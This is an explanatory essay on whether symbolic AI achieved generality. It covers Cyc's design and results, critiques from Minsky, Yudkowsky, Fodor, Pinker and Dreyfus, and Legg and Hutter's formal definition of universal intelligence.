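McCarthy wanted the right language before he built the database, but Douglas Lenat and Edward Feigenbaum wanted to start building. Feigenbaum had helped create Dendral, an early expert system for chemistry, and Lenat was leading Cyc, a project to write down common sense by hand. *On the Thresholds of Knowledge* (Lenat and Feigenbaum, 1987) argues that AI already had adequate reasoning methods but lacked knowledge.

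Their Knowledge Principle attributes a program's competence mainly to specific knowledge about its domain. Dendral illustrates it. Given the formula C<sub>20</sub>H<sub>43</sub>N, the program had to work out how the atoms might be connected. Each source of knowledge left fewer candidates:

| Knowledge added | Candidate structures left |
|---|---|
| Limits of three-dimensional space | 42,867,912 |
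| Number of bonds each atom can form | 14,715,814 |
| Rules of thumb for mass spectra | 1,284,792 |
| First principles of chemistry | 1,074,648 |
| Rules for nuclear magnetic resonance data | 1 |

First principles removed the smallest share, and rules about one kind of laboratory measurement removed the largest. The shares would have differed if Dendral's builders had added the knowledge in another order, but the example still supports the claim that specialized knowledge can replace a very large search.

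To support a claim about generality, Lenat and Feigenbaum propose the Breadth Hypothesis. In unexpected situations, they argue, an intelligent system must fall back on increasingly general knowledge or draw analogies with specific knowledge from distant fields. An engineer with an unfamiliar faulty circuit can use general electronics, compare the circuit to water pipes, or switch the device off and on. An expert system has no such knowledge to fall back on, so a program for diagnosing skin diseases might diagnose measles in a ten-year-old car with reddish spots.

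Their factory example illustrates the missing knowledge. An expert system that schedules milling machines contains only the details its builders thought the job required. If someone accidentally drills a hole through a machine's base plate, people can work out that the machine can still mill large parts but that small ones might fall through, even if they have never imagined such an accident.

Lenat and Feigenbaum conceded that they had less evidence for the Breadth Hypothesis than for the Knowledge Principle. Much of it came from programs that had failed for lack of breadth. Lenat's program AM, for example, began with 100 simple mathematical concepts and a few hundred rules of thumb. It produced many surprises, but he blamed its eventual limits on how little it started with. Such cases suggest that a lack of breadth is harmful, but they don't show that adding breadth would produce a system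 that copes with new situations. Lenat and Feigenbaum wanted to settle that question by building one.

They set out three stages. People would first write a large knowledge base by hand. The system would then learn faster by reading, and once it reached the limits of human knowledge, it would make its own discoveries. They expected the first stage to need fewer than a million frames, each a record of one concept and its properties. One estimate behind that figure came from multiplying 30,000 encyclopedia articles by 30 frames per article. Minsky's came from multiplying four new memories an hour by the number of hours between birth and adulthood.

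### What Cyc's builders wrote down

Lenat's team worked through an encyclopedia, looking for what each writer assumed readers already knew. If a writer explains that people consume coke to turn ore into metal, readers can infer that coke and ore are worth less than metal. The team would then generalize that the products of commercial processes are worth more than what goes into them.

Cyc's builders could sometimes write one general rule in place of a vast number of specific ones. In *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI*, Lenat and Marcus (2023) give the example of working out whether Bullwinkle the moose and Mickey Mouse are the same individual. A rule that nothing is both a moose and a mouse would settle it, but covering the 10,000 most common kinds of living thing this way would take about a hundred million rules. The builders instead gave the system the standard biological classification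 and a single rule that two groups share no members unless one contains the other. Like the argument for canning, this rule covers cases that nobody has listed.

Nearly all of Cyc's assertions are true only by default. To judge whether a person watching his daughter take her first step is smiling, Cyc can combine the assumptions that daughters are children, people love their children, a first step is an achievement, the achievements of people we love make us happy, and happy people smile. Together these form an argument that he is probably smiling, but another argument could outweigh it. Under Cyc's rules for comparing arguments, specific ones take precedence over general ones. Most Spaniards speak Spanish at home, but if most residents of Vitoria speak Basque at home, Cyc should conclude that Fred from Vitoria probably does too.

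Cyc's builders also divided its knowledge base into contexts called "microtheories", each a set of assertions that share certain assumptions. Jedi exist in the Star Wars microtheory but not in the real-world one. By 2023 Cyc had about 10,000 named microtheories and could create others by combining them. Lenat and Feigenbaum had argued that a large knowledge base needs to be consistent only locally. They pointed out that physics had advanced for decades with incompatible wave and particle models of light. When a new assertion seemed to contradict an old one, a software tool alerted the person entering it, who could then put the two in different microtheories.

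McCarthy's contexts became a working part of a large system, but people still had to supply much of the judgement, checking by hand where each assertion belonged.

### A general language and 1,100 special reasoners

Cyc also had to be rewritten. It began with frames and simple if-then rules, but over the first several years its builders found that these could not express much of what people say. By the late 1980s they had moved to CycL, a logical language in which statements can be about other statements, including what one person believes another person wants.

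Inference in CycL was very slow. McCarthy and Hayes had distinguished a system's knowledge from its method of finding the right consequence, and had held that generality was easier to study in the knowledge. Cyc also separates the two. It stores each assertion in CycL but keeps copies in other forms for special reasoners, each of which handles one type of problem quickly. One stores every chain of physical locations in advance, so Cyc can look up whether Austin is in the Milky Way without following dozens of links. Others solve quadratic equations or balance chemical equations. Cyc had 20 such reasoners in 1989 and more than 1,100 by 2023.

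Cyc kept a general theorem prover as a last resort. Lenat noticed that, over decades, more than a million queries in a row had reached it and timed out. His team switched it off about ten years before the 2023 paper, and according to Lenat and Marcus, the only effect was that Cyc sometimes ran a little faster.

When Cyc was too slow in a new application, its staff showed its reasoning to human experts, asked how they avoided such long chains, and often wrote another special reasoner. This matters for the claim that general knowledge makes a general system, because Cyc's facts were available for any purpose, but using them quickly for a new one could still require extra work by people. Lenat and Feigenbaum could reply that such shortcuts are themselves knowledge, but a new subject could still require new code as well as new facts.

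### What four decades produced

Lenat (1995) reported in *CYC* that a person-century of work had yielded about 100,000 general concepts and a million axioms. He had high hopes that language understanding and machine learning would follow within ten years. Tsai (2025), in *Obituary for Cyc*, quotes the verdict of Yuxi Liu, who wrote a history of the project from archival research: Cyc failed, and the breakthrough that Lenat repeatedly predicted never came. Liu puts its size at about 30 million assertions and its cost at $200 million. The 1987 forecast for the stage of writing by hand looks like this beside the outcome:

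| | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Contents | Under a million frames | About 30 million assertions |
| Labour | About 200 person-years | About 2,000 person-years |
| Cost | $50 million | About $200 million |
| Time | About 10 years | About 40 years |

Frames and assertions are different units, so the first row shows only roughly how far the project exceeded its plan. The other rows are easier to compare. In 2023, people were still checking each axiom by hand.

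Cyc did have practical uses. In a project with the Cleveland Clinic, it looked for chains of causes that could explain statistical links between patients' mutations and their diseases. One chain led from a mutation, through a protein and a series of reactions, to early osteoporosis. It also implied that the patient should have slightly raised levels of a form of vitamin D, which researchers could check against the patient database. MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016) describes a possible case of insider dealing that Cyc detected. An organizational chart showed that two people had once sat next to each other, and Cyc contained the common-sense rule that people who sit together know each other.

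In the second case, a fact that nobody had written for fraud detection helped to detect a possible fraud, which is the kind of reuse McCarthy had in mind. But the company's staff also interviewed experts and read documents for each application, then entered what they learned. Most of the published examples come from Cyc's own builders, and without results on public benchmarks it is hard to tell how much the common-sense knowledge contributed.

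Few programs outside the company used the knowledge base. *Building Trustworthy AI by Addressing its 16+2 Desiderata with Goal-Directed Commonsense Reasoning* (2025) describes the outside reception of Cyc as lukewarm and suggests that one reason may be that Cyc is a closed system. Wolfram (2023), in *Remembering Doug Lenat (1950–2023) and His Quest to Capture the World*, calls Cyc "a magnificent experiment", though he never managed to use it.

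The experiment is stronger evidence against the plan for acquiring knowledge than against the value of breadth. Lenat and Feigenbaum had expected that, once enough knowledge had been written by hand, the program would learn mainly by reading. They had dismissed the hope that a large enough neural network would make the hand-written knowledge unnecessary. By 2023, Lenat and Marcus were proposing that language models translate English into CycL for Cyc to correct. They tried GPT-3, an early model, on a question about touching a blue object in Paris on a certain date. Its formula wrongly represented the date as touching the object, but they thought that repairing such a formula might be easier than getting Cyc to understand the English unaided. They also acknowledged that Cyc's knowledge was often not broad enough, while chatbots trained on text could already talk about almost anything.

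## The charge that symbolic inference is general only within a domain

GPS, MYCIN and Cyc each contained a part that worked the same way on every subject, but people had to prepare a subject before that part could do anything with it. Critics of symbolic AI conclude that these programs were much less general than they looked. An inference engine accepts any rules, they argue, but solves only the kinds of problem its programmers have already analysed. Its generality is domain-bound. It handles every case inside a prepared domain, including cases nobody listed, but when the domain widens, the rules give wrong answers or none, and the engine cannot write better ones. In the critics' view, the programmers did the intelligent part of the work when they decided what the domain contained and which of its features mattered.

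Critics have reached this conclusion by several arguments, and a reply that defeats one of them can leave the others standing.

### Rules that gather exceptions

Terry Winograd's program SHRDLU operated in a well-known prepared domain, a simulated world of blocks that it moved in response to commands in something like English. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus (1992), in *What Computers Still Can't Do*, recalls that by the late 1960s researchers expected to reach real intelligence by extending such micro-worlds, combining them and making them more realistic. They then tried to write programs that understood children's stories, but the programs lacked the common sense of a four-year-old.

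Minsky (1990), in *Logical vs. Analogical or Symbolic vs. Connectionist or Neat vs. Scruffy*, argues that a specialty exists because somebody has found a model of one part of reality that is useful even when cut off from everything else. Its rules work reliably within that part, so a rule in a "toy" domain looks general until people broaden the domain and find "more and more exceptions" to it. Minsky points to robots that could compete with trained workers at assembling machinery but could not help with ordinary housework. Factories, unlike homes, constrain the conditions a robot meets.

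The difficulty is clear in a small program for diagnosing cars, which Luger (2025) uses in *Current AI* to demonstrate how expert systems search. Under one of its four rules, an engine is getting petrol if there is petrol in the tank and the carburettor. Under another, the spark plugs are at fault if the engine is getting petrol and turns over. Both rules are sensible for an old petrol car with a handful of possible faults. But a car with fuel injection has no carburettor, so the program cannot use its rule to conclude that the engine is getting petrol. A diesel engine has no spark plugs, and an electric car has no fuel tank. Nothing in the rules limits them to old petrol cars, because a person who writes such rules takes the limits for granted.

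Defenders of logic can answer that the trouble lies in the rules about cars, not in the inference. First-order logic, the standard logical language, has names, properties, relations, and the words "all" and "some". Its inference steps apply to any subject. We can infer "this is a B" from "every A is a B" and "this is an A", whether the As are bacteria or spark plugs. Kurt Gödel proved in 1929 that a fixed set of such steps can derive everything that follows from any set of premises in this logic. So the charge is false if it means that symbolic inference stops being valid at the edge of a domain. But the premises fail there, and valid reasoning from premises about carburettors will not find the fault in an electric car.

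Non-monotonic logic, which lets new information cancel a conclusion, is a more direct reply to Minsky, who complained that symbolic systems were too constrained to deal with exceptions. If twenty circumstances can each upset a rule, writing a separate rule for every combination of them takes 2<sup>20</sup>, or 1,048,576, rules. As long as the circumstances do not interact, an author can instead write one default rule and twenty further sentences, one for each circumstance. But the author still has to think of the circumstances, and McCarthy found that he could always think of more. A default rule gives a wrong answer whenever an unrecorded exception applies.

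In Scientific American's *Could Symbolic AI Unlock Human-Like Intelligence?* (2025), the roboticist Leslie Kaelbling says that symbolic knowledge helps a system carry what it has learned from one situation to another, but loses accuracy on subjects where the rules have many exceptions. Cyc, for example, assumes by default that people love their children, but some do not. Kaelbling thinks people should use symbols only where they help, and that Cyc's attempt to "turn common sense into math" was almost surely a bad idea.

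Minsky's argument therefore holds for everyday subjects but is weak for subjects that people have defined exactly. For example, a program that contains the rules of chess will not encounter a legal move that those rules don't cover.

### Genericity and generality

In *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence*, Yudkowsky (2002) makes a distinction that challenges the reply that logic applies to every subject: "Genericity is not the same as generality." People can apply a generic tool to many kinds of problem, but it may be unable to solve most of them, whereas a system with generality solves them.

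Yudkowsky's examples of generic methods are neural networks and evolutionary computation, which improves candidate solutions by varying them and keeping the best. People can train either on any problem that can be solved by gradual improvement with the computing power they have. Theorem provers and production systems can likewise be applied to any subject. Yudkowsky calls all of these standalone algorithms, and he thinks researchers kept reusing them because they were useful immediately and didn't need much existing machinery. A semantic network, which represents knowledge as concepts joined by labelled links, is simple enough to write on paper. He contrasts these tools with EURISKO, a program by Lenat that modified its own rules of thumb. He thinks EURISKO was probably at least as general as the usual tools, but later projects hardly used its design. He guesses that this was because Lenat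 had not released the code and nobody could rebuild something so complex in an afternoon.

GPS, which solved small puzzles, fits the description of a generic tool. So does the method behind Friedberg's program, which learned only to move a single bit. In both cases, people could state a far wider range of problems for the program than it could solve.

The distinction shows that a method can apply to every problem without solving every problem, but it does not establish that a generic method must stay weak. Yudkowsky makes success depend on the available computing power, so the same method may solve few problems on one machine and many on a later one. This had already happened in chess when he wrote, since Deep Blue had won by brute-force search. He also does not specify how much a tool must solve to count as general. His main examples include neural networks, so his complaint covers most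 of the AI of the period, whether or not it used symbols.

### A table of eighteen billion billion sums

Yudkowsky also thought that symbolic programs were weak because their builders tried to imitate high-level thought without the processes underneath it. He illustrated the mistake with arithmetic.

Suppose a computer stores each number as 32 bits, or binary digits. There are then 2<sup>32</sup> different numbers, about 4.3 billion. A research team that does not know how the processor adds might build an "expert system" for addition by recording facts one at a time: two and two make four, twenty-one and sixteen make thirty-seven. To finish, it needs an entry for every pair of numbers:

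2<sup>32</sup> × 2<sup>32</sup> = 2<sup>64</sup> ≈ 1.8 × 10<sup>19</sup>

That is eighteen billion billion entries. At a million entries a second, the team would need about 585,000 years.

The processor does not store sums. It works through the columns from right to left, and in each one it looks at three bits: one from each number and one carried from the previous column. It writes a 1 if the number of 1s among them is odd, and it carries a 1 if there are at least two. In binary, 21 is 10101 and 16 is 10000, so the addition goes like this:

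| Column, from the right | Bit from 21 | Bit from 16 | Carried in | Written | Carried out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 6 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The written bits, read from the bottom up, are 100101, which is 37. Three bits have only eight combinations, so a rule with eight cases, used 32 times, replaces the whole table. The rule gives the right answer even for pairs of numbers that nobody has ever added.

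Yudkowsky imagines that the team would attribute its troubles to a "common-sense problem" for addition and start internet projects to collect the missing sums. Philosophers would say that "thirty-seven" gets its meaning from the thirty-seven objects it refers to in the world, while the program's designers would insist that the token gets its meaning from its relations to other tokens. Optimists would say that earlier projects had failed only because computers were too slow.

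He admits that the analogy is partly unfair. Even if the team would have exactly these troubles, that does not prove that AI's troubles had the same cause. The analogy is also unfair to the table, because its entries contain real regularities, and a Martian who read them could work out that they described addition. He thinks a semantic network is worse off because it leaves out several layers of organization, not just one.

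There is a further difficulty, which the example itself raises. The adding procedure is symbolic. It combines two tokens, 0 and 1, according to fixed rules, and it would work equally well if the tokens stood for nothing. First-order logic can also define addition in two sentences, where *s*(*y*) means the number after *y*:

- *x* + 0 = *x*
- *x* + *s*(*y*) = *s*(*x* + *y*)

A program that reasons from these sentences can derive every sum in the table, though slowly. The example is therefore an objection to storing results case by case, which symbolic researchers were often trying to avoid. Cyc's builders, for example, tried to avoid it with a single rule about moose, mice and other living things.

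The example does not settle whether common sense has anything like the rule for adding bits. Cyc's builders wrote about 30 million assertions and did not find one. Yudkowsky proposes that people often generate common-sense knowledge by picturing things. He asks the reader to imagine a triangular light bulb. When he tried it, the flat triangle became a glass pyramid with the bulb's base attached. The edges were smoothed, apparently because sharp glass cuts people, and the whole process seemed to take less than a second. On this account, nobody needs a stored fact about triangular bulbs, or about milling machines with holes in them. He offers the exercise as an illustration, not as evidence, and says imagery would account for many cases of the common-sense problem but not all.

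### Names without contents

A symbolic program represents a light bulb with a token such as `lightbulb`, which has no internal structure. What the program can do with it depends on the links and rules that include it. Yudkowsky suggests a test: if all the tokens in a semantic network were replaced with random names, nobody could work out whether G0025 used to mean "hamburger" or "chair". He cites the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad's comparison with someone trying to learn Chinese as a first language from a dictionary written entirely in Chinese.

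The test establishes less than it seems to, because a program whose tokens are all renamed consistently still draws the same conclusions under different names. In van Melle's exercise with the car horn, "organism" sometimes stood for "cause", and the rules about the horn still worked. An inference engine can serve many subjects because its operation doesn't depend on what its tokens mean. A large network may also pass the test more easily than a small one, since fewer sets of meanings would fit a rich pattern of links.

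Bare tokens matter more when a question goes beyond the links that people have supplied, such as whether a frozen hamburger could hold a door open. A person who has handled one can judge its weight and hardness, even if nobody has told them anything about hamburgers and doors. The program has only its assertions, so it may find the answer if they cover weight, hardness and doors, but the token itself can't make up for any that are missing. The complaint about tokens therefore bears on generality, because the program's domain extends only as far as the written links.

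### What the programmers had already done

Luger describes symbolic AI as an approach that requires explicit symbols to represent the things and relations in a problem domain. Somebody has to choose those things and relations, and a good choice can make the problem much easier to solve. In noughts and crosses, there are 9!, or 362,880, ways to fill the board move by move. Because the board is symmetrical, the nine opening moves can be reduced to three: a corner, the middle of a side, and the centre. Symmetry in the second move reduces the total further, to 12 × 7!, or 60,480. This abstraction, which a person supplied by looking at the board, leaves the program with a sixth of the original paths to search.

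Even programs that learned their own rules depended on such choices. Luger describes ID3, an algorithm that builds a decision tree, which is a sequence of questions leading to a verdict. In a simplified example, a bank wants to predict the credit risk of new customers from the records of 14 earlier ones, which list each customer's credit history, debt, collateral and income. ID3 uses a mathematical measure of information to find the question that best separates the risky customers from the safe ones. The first question is about income, and the finished tree doesn't use collateral at all. ID3 could therefore select the relevant features itself, which MYCIN could not do. But it could select only from the four that somebody had recorded, so it could not discover that the real cause of default was, for example, the closure of a local factory.

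Minsky explains why no list of features suits every purpose. Two armchairs of the same shape may be equally comfortable, but they differ for other purposes if one is heavier, more fragile or more expensive. Whether the chairs count as similar depends on what somebody wants to do with them. A description written for one purpose may leave out the feature needed for another.

Lenat saw this danger too. In a passage that Dreyfus quotes, he warned that builders who choose their basic concepts to suit one task will succeed in the short run but find themselves "painted into a corner" when they try to scale the program up. He therefore avoided tying Cyc's categories to any particular use. Dreyfus objected that a computer with millions of facts "organized for no particular purpose" has to work out which of them are relevant each time. Builders who select the features for a single task do that work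 for the program, but they also tie it to that task.

A good reply to the general complaint about programmers' choices is that every system starts with some structure. Minsky notes that even a neural network with a seemingly neutral design has a built-in assumption about which things are similar. People are born with bodies and senses. If supplied structure disqualified a system from being general, no system would be general. The complaint has to be about how much structure people supplied and whether the system could replace it when it proved unsuitable.

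The symbolic programs of the period do badly on that question, with a few partial exceptions. Soar's builders listed creating new representations among the things it could not do. Lenat's AM did develop new mathematical concepts from the hundred it started with, and Yudkowsky considers AM and EURISKO significant achievements, though he notes that their results were controversial and perhaps mildly exaggerated. This criticism is the best supported of those the critics make, because the builders themselves reported most of the evidence. It concerns where a program's symbols came from and is not an objection to reasoning with symbols once a system has suitable ones.

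### Local steps and global judgements

The word "local" has two meanings in this debate. In the argument about toy domains, a program is local if it works on only one subject. In *The Mind Doesn't Work That Way*, the philosopher Jerry Fodor (2000) calls a mental process local if it depends only on the thought it is working on, regardless of what else the thinker believes. A program can be local in one sense but not the other. A theorem prover works on any subject, but its steps are purely local in Fodor's sense. A chess program might weigh everything it represents before each move and still be able only to play chess.

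*What Computations (Still, Still) Can't Do* (Wilson, 2004) quotes Fodor's explanation of why computation is local. A computer responds to the syntax of a sentence, meaning its parts and their arrangement. Syntax can be read from the sentence alone, just as spelling can be read from the word alone. From "if it rains, the match is off" and "it rains", a program can derive "the match is off" by matching shapes, regardless of what else is in its memory.

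Fodor was no enemy of this idea. He calls the computational theory by far the best theory of cognition available, and he thinks it fits local processes well. His doubts concern judgements that seem to depend on a whole set of beliefs, such as whether a plan is simple or which explanation is the most plausible. The philosophers Ludwig and Schneider (2008), in *Fodor's Challenge to the Classical Computational Theory of Mind*, quote his example. The thought that there will be no wind tomorrow complicates a plan to sail to Chicago, but not a plan to drive there. In outline, the argument runs:

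1. How much a belief complicates a plan affects how people think.
2. The same belief complicates one plan and makes no difference to another.
3. A computation responds only to the belief's syntax, which is the same in both cases.
4. So computation cannot explain the difference.

Ludwig and Schneider reply that a thing can make the same contribution everywhere and still have different effects. Adding a gram of matter to the Moon hardly changes its size, but adding the same gram to a star might make it collapse if it is already close to collapsing. Fodor himself gave a similar case. Adding "John loves Mary" to a text always contributes three words, but whether the total becomes odd or even depends on how many words were already there. In the same way, the syntax of "no wind tomorrow" can stay constant while its effect depends on the plan it is combined with.

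They add that the argument is self-defeating. Fodor defines a belief's simplicity as whatever determines how much the belief complicates any theory it is added to. Anything that fits this definition belongs to the belief in every context, but his argument requires simplicity to vary with context.

The psychologist Steven Pinker (2005), in *So How Does the Mind Work?*, makes a simpler objection to the sailing example. Even the stupidest reasoning system, he writes, would check the wind before sailing but not before driving. He also describes how local steps can produce a global result, using the Necker cube, a line drawing that people can see as a cube facing either of two ways. A network can represent each possible reading of each part, such as "this corner is nearer than that one". Compatible readings strengthen each other, and conflicting ones weaken each other. Each adjustment involves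 only linked readings, but the network settles into one consistent cube. Researchers had built symbolic networks of this general kind by 1975, so Pinker's reply does not require giving up symbols.

Wilson questions both the claim that computation is local and the claim that thought is global. A token's shape has an effect only in a system whose rules respond to that shape, so computation depends on more than the token. Fodor supports the claim that thought is global by appealing to standards of rationality, such as preferring simpler theories. Those standards describe how people ought to reason, and people with limited time and memory may only approximate them.

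These replies refute Fodor's argument that computation could not, in principle, produce global judgements. They leave a practical difficulty, which Ludwig and Schneider call the relevance problem and distinguish from his argument. Any belief may be relevant to any other. The thought that it is cold might remind someone of Beethoven's Ninth Symphony because it was cold on the day they first heard it. If a program has to examine every fact to find the relevant ones, the search takes longer as its memory grows. Thirty million assertions form about 450 trillion pairs, and a useful conclusion may need more than two facts. People find the facts they need quickly, and nobody thinks they do it by going through everything they know.

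Fodor argues that heuristics, the obvious answer, don't solve the problem because choosing a heuristic raises the same problem. In an example that Pinker quotes, a man who cannot decide whether to invest in potato futures might simply follow Jones's advice. But how far he should trust Jones depends on what else he believes about Jones and about the market. Pinker answers that this assumes people decide such things reliably, when during the dot-com bubble they took advice from their brothers-in-law, confident strangers on the telephone and glossy brochures. He also thinks Fodor sets the standard too high by taking examples from the history of science, where thousands of people worked for centuries and historians left out the false starts.

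Pinker's reply lowers the standard a program has to meet but does not remove it. People often choose bad investments, yet they understand an ordinary remark within a second or so by drawing on the right few facts. The history of Cyc suggests how hard this is for a program with a large store of general knowledge, since its builders had to keep writing special reasoners to get answers quickly. The relevance problem is therefore a real, empirical obstacle for such systems. Ludwig and Schneider see no reason in principle why researchers could not solve it.

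### Context and know-how

Fodor knew that his pessimism resembled Dreyfus's. *Holism Without Tears* quotes a 1983 passage in which Fodor imagines "a Dreyfus" asking cognitive scientists to justify their faith in the digital computer. Dreyfus, however, thought that the search for relevant facts started from a false picture of the mind. In his view, people notice what matters because they know how to deal with things and with other people, not because they first collect neutral facts and then work out which ones matter. He doubted that anyone could write this know-how down as facts and rules.

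Dreyfus's main example is gift-giving. The anthropologist Pierre Bourdieu studied a society in which someone who receives a gift must wait and then return a different one. Handing back an identical object at once is an insult, because it amounts to refusing the gift. The same act can mean different things at different times, but members of the society have no trouble with this. According to Dreyfus, they don't identify the occasion and derive a suitable present from a list of its features, which only a stranger would need. Someone who has mastered the custom can even introduce a new kind of present that a database of accepted gifts could not have predicted, and that others recognize only afterwards as exactly right.

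Dreyfus finds the same dependence on know-how in one of Lenat's examples: "Mary saw a dog in the window. She wanted it." Readers take "it" to mean the dog. If the second sentence is "She smashed it" or "She pressed her nose up against it", they take it to mean the window. Dreyfus thinks that readers imagine themselves in Mary's place, drawing on their experience of wanting things and of having something solid in the way. Lenat thought that a program could interpret such sentences using descriptions of emotion, perception and movement, as long as they were detailed enough for simple reasoning about people.

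The argument about know-how also rests on an account of skill that Dreyfus took from his brother Stuart. A beginner at chess follows rules about features anyone can identify, such as which pieces remain on the board. With experience, the player starts to see weaknesses and opportunities, and a grandmaster sees the right move almost immediately. Feigenbaum had argued that people who once followed a rule for tying their shoelaces still follow it unconsciously. Dreyfus compares this to claiming that cyclists who learned with training wheels must now be using invisible ones.

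This account describes how skill feels, and critics pointed out that the underlying mechanism might still consist of rules. In Soar, for example, chunking replaces a search with a rule that produces the response at once. A person who worked this way might well report that the right move just came to mind. Soar shows that a quick response without conscious deliberation is compatible with rules, though it does not prove that people work this way.

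Newell and Simon could also point out that no rival theory was as specific as theirs. Dreyfus had little answer to this at first. He and his brother suggested that the brain might store something like holograms of past situations, an idea he later admitted was not convincing. Neural networks gave him a better answer, so the lack of a rival no longer favored symbolic AI. A network can learn from examples to match responses to situations, without anyone supplying rules about the situations' features.

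He also contrasted people, who recall relevant knowledge more easily the more they know about a situation, with symbolic programs, which tend to slow down as they store more. Lenat acknowledged the slowdown and proposed adding knowledge about which knowledge to use. Dreyfus expected this to make matters worse, because the program would have even more facts to search. In practice, learning slowed Soar down on some tasks but made it much faster on others. Cyc's special reasoners restored much of its speed, though people had to write them.

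Dreyfus accepted that nobody had proved symbolic AI impossible, but he claimed that it had become a "degenerating research program", which begins with impressive results in a limited domain and then stalls as researchers try to extend it. This forecast was largely right about Cyc. Lenat gave his project a 60 percent chance of success around 1991, and it never reached the stage of learning mainly by reading. But the failure does not establish Dreyfus's explanation. Cyc might have stalled because its builders had to enter everything by hand, even if facts and rules could in principle capture know-how. Dreyfus's argument would count against symbols themselves if it were right, but neither side has settled whether it is.

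### Symbols, and who supplies them

Minsky blamed the failures he described on researchers rather than on symbols. He thought they cared too much about logical consistency and proof while the subject was still immature, and therefore built rigid systems. He was just as critical of the neural networks of 1990, which were good at recognizing patterns but could not handle the search and complex structures that reasoning requires. Their builders saw it as a virtue to give them as little structure as possible. Minsky wanted systems that combined several kinds of representation.

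Later work of that kind makes it possible to separate symbolic reasoning from hand-written symbols. The AI researcher Jiayuan Mao described to Scientific American a system that answers questions about pictures of simple objects, such as whether the rubber object is behind the green one. A neural network recognizes the objects, and a symbolic algorithm then reasons about how they are related. She said that a neural network alone would need 700,000 training examples to reach 99 percent accuracy, while the combined system needs a tenth as many and still reaches 92 percent with a hundredth as many.

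MYCIN's users had to enter the facts of each case, whereas here nobody has to type in a description of each picture, and the symbolic part greatly reduces the training needed. This is evidence that reasoning with symbols can help a system generalize once it can get them from the world. But rubber balls and glass cubes are another toy domain, so Minsky's objection still applies. Mao went somewhat further with a robot that encountered unfamiliar objects while washing dishes or making tea, and her combined system did much better than one based on neural networks.

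Joining the two kinds of program is not enough. Brandon Colelough, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, told Scientific American that a combined system needs a "conductor" that monitors its thinking and decides how to use each part. He thinks AlphaGeometry, Google DeepMind's program for olympiad mathematics problems, does this well in a limited context, and he would count a conductor that worked in any domain as AGI. Mao hopes for systems that invent their own symbols and ways of reasoning with them, perhaps by discovering a concept as useful as mass or π that no person has yet thought of.

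## Generality as success across all computable environments

The dispute over symbols is about what goes on inside a machine, but Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter consider only how well the machine performs. In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), they define intelligence as "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". They would count a machine as intelligent even if it succeeded by looking up every answer in an impossibly large table. On this view, a complete table of sums is as good as the rule for adding bits, because it gives the same answers.

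Legg and Hutter wanted an absolute scale that could cover a fly, a chess program and a machine far more capable than any person, so their definition does not mention people. An IQ score compares a person with a population, which is little help in measuring machines that differ enormously in ability and may not share our senses.

### Agents, environments and rewards

An agent is anything that chooses actions, and an environment is whatever responds to them. After each action, the environment returns an observation and a reward, which is a number between 0 and 1. The agent's goal is to collect as much reward as possible. It can learn a task from the rewards without having it explained in words, as a dog learns a trick from treats.

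In one of Legg and Hutter's examples, the environment tosses two 50-cent coins and the agent guesses how many will land heads. If it is right, it keeps the coins. With fair coins, exactly one head comes up half the time, so an agent that always guesses "one" earns an average of 50 cents a round, which is the most any strategy can average. If the coins are biased, an agent that keeps count of the results can notice the bias and change its guess.

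Which of two agents earns more total reward can depend on when counting stops. Suppose one agent quickly finds a way to earn 0.9 in every round. Another explores for 80 rounds, earning 0.2 on average, and then earns 1 in every round. After 100 rounds the first agent leads by 90 to 36, but after 1,000 the second leads by 936 to 900. To avoid choosing a cut-off, Legg and Hutter admit only environments whose rewards can never total more than 1. How much early success counts then depends on the environment. An agent's value in an environment is its expected total reward there.

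### Why simple environments count for more

Legg and Hutter's "wide range" covers every environment that a computer program could describe, including those that involve chance. Because there are infinitely many, they can't all have equal shares of a finite total, so some have to count for more than others.

Legg and Hutter give more weight to simple environments, and justify this by Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. Most people continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10. But the formula 2*k*<sup>4</sup> − 20*k*<sup>3</sup> + 70*k*<sup>2</sup> − 98*k* + 48 also produces the first four numbers, and its fifth is 58. Intelligence tests treat 10 as correct because the rule behind it is simpler. An agent that prefers simpler explanations will sometimes be wrong, so Legg and Hutter want a measure that rewards this preference on average.

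Legg and Hutter measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that produces something. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity because a short program can print a zero a trillion times. A long series of coin tosses almost always has high complexity because the shortest program for it has to contain more or less the whole series. The length also depends on the computer that runs the program, which they call the reference machine.

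Every extra bit of complexity halves an environment's weight. An environment with complexity 3 has a weight of 2<sup>−3</sup>, or 1/8, and one with complexity 10 has a weight of 1/1,024. These are also the chances of producing a particular program of that length by tossing a coin for each bit. The whole formula is:

Υ(π) = Σ<sub>μ</sub> 2<sup>−K(μ)</sup> × V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent, μ is an environment, K(μ) is the environment's complexity, and V(π, μ) is the agent's value in it. The sum (Σ) of the products for all the environments is Υ (upsilon), the agent's universal intelligence.

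### Which agents score well

Legg and Hutter compare several agents to see whether the formula ranks them sensibly. An agent that acts at random scores low because it cannot exploit even the simplest pattern. A slightly better agent keeps a table of how much reward each action has brought after each observation. It chooses the most rewarding action 90 percent of the time and a random one otherwise. This agent scores higher than Deep Blue, which is superb at chess but misses trivial patterns everywhere else. Chess also counts for little in the formula because it is a complex environment. EMYCIN would do badly too, since nobody would be there to write rules for each new environment.

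Planning raises the score further. In an environment modelled on a playground slide, resting at the bottom earns a small reward, while climbing earns nothing but lets the agent slide down for a larger one. Resting for the first two rounds earns 3/64, while climbing and then sliding earns 1/4. An agent that considers only the next reward will normally rest, but one that looks two rounds ahead will climb.

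AIXI, a theoretical agent that Hutter had designed earlier, achieves the highest possible score. It initially treats every computable environment as possible and assigns higher probability to simpler ones. As it acts, it rules out or downgrades environments that don't fit its observations. Before each action, it considers every possible future in every remaining environment and chooses the action with the highest expected total reward. No computer could run AIXI, because no algorithm can compute Kolmogorov complexity in general. Even if one could, the planning would take an impractical amount of computation.

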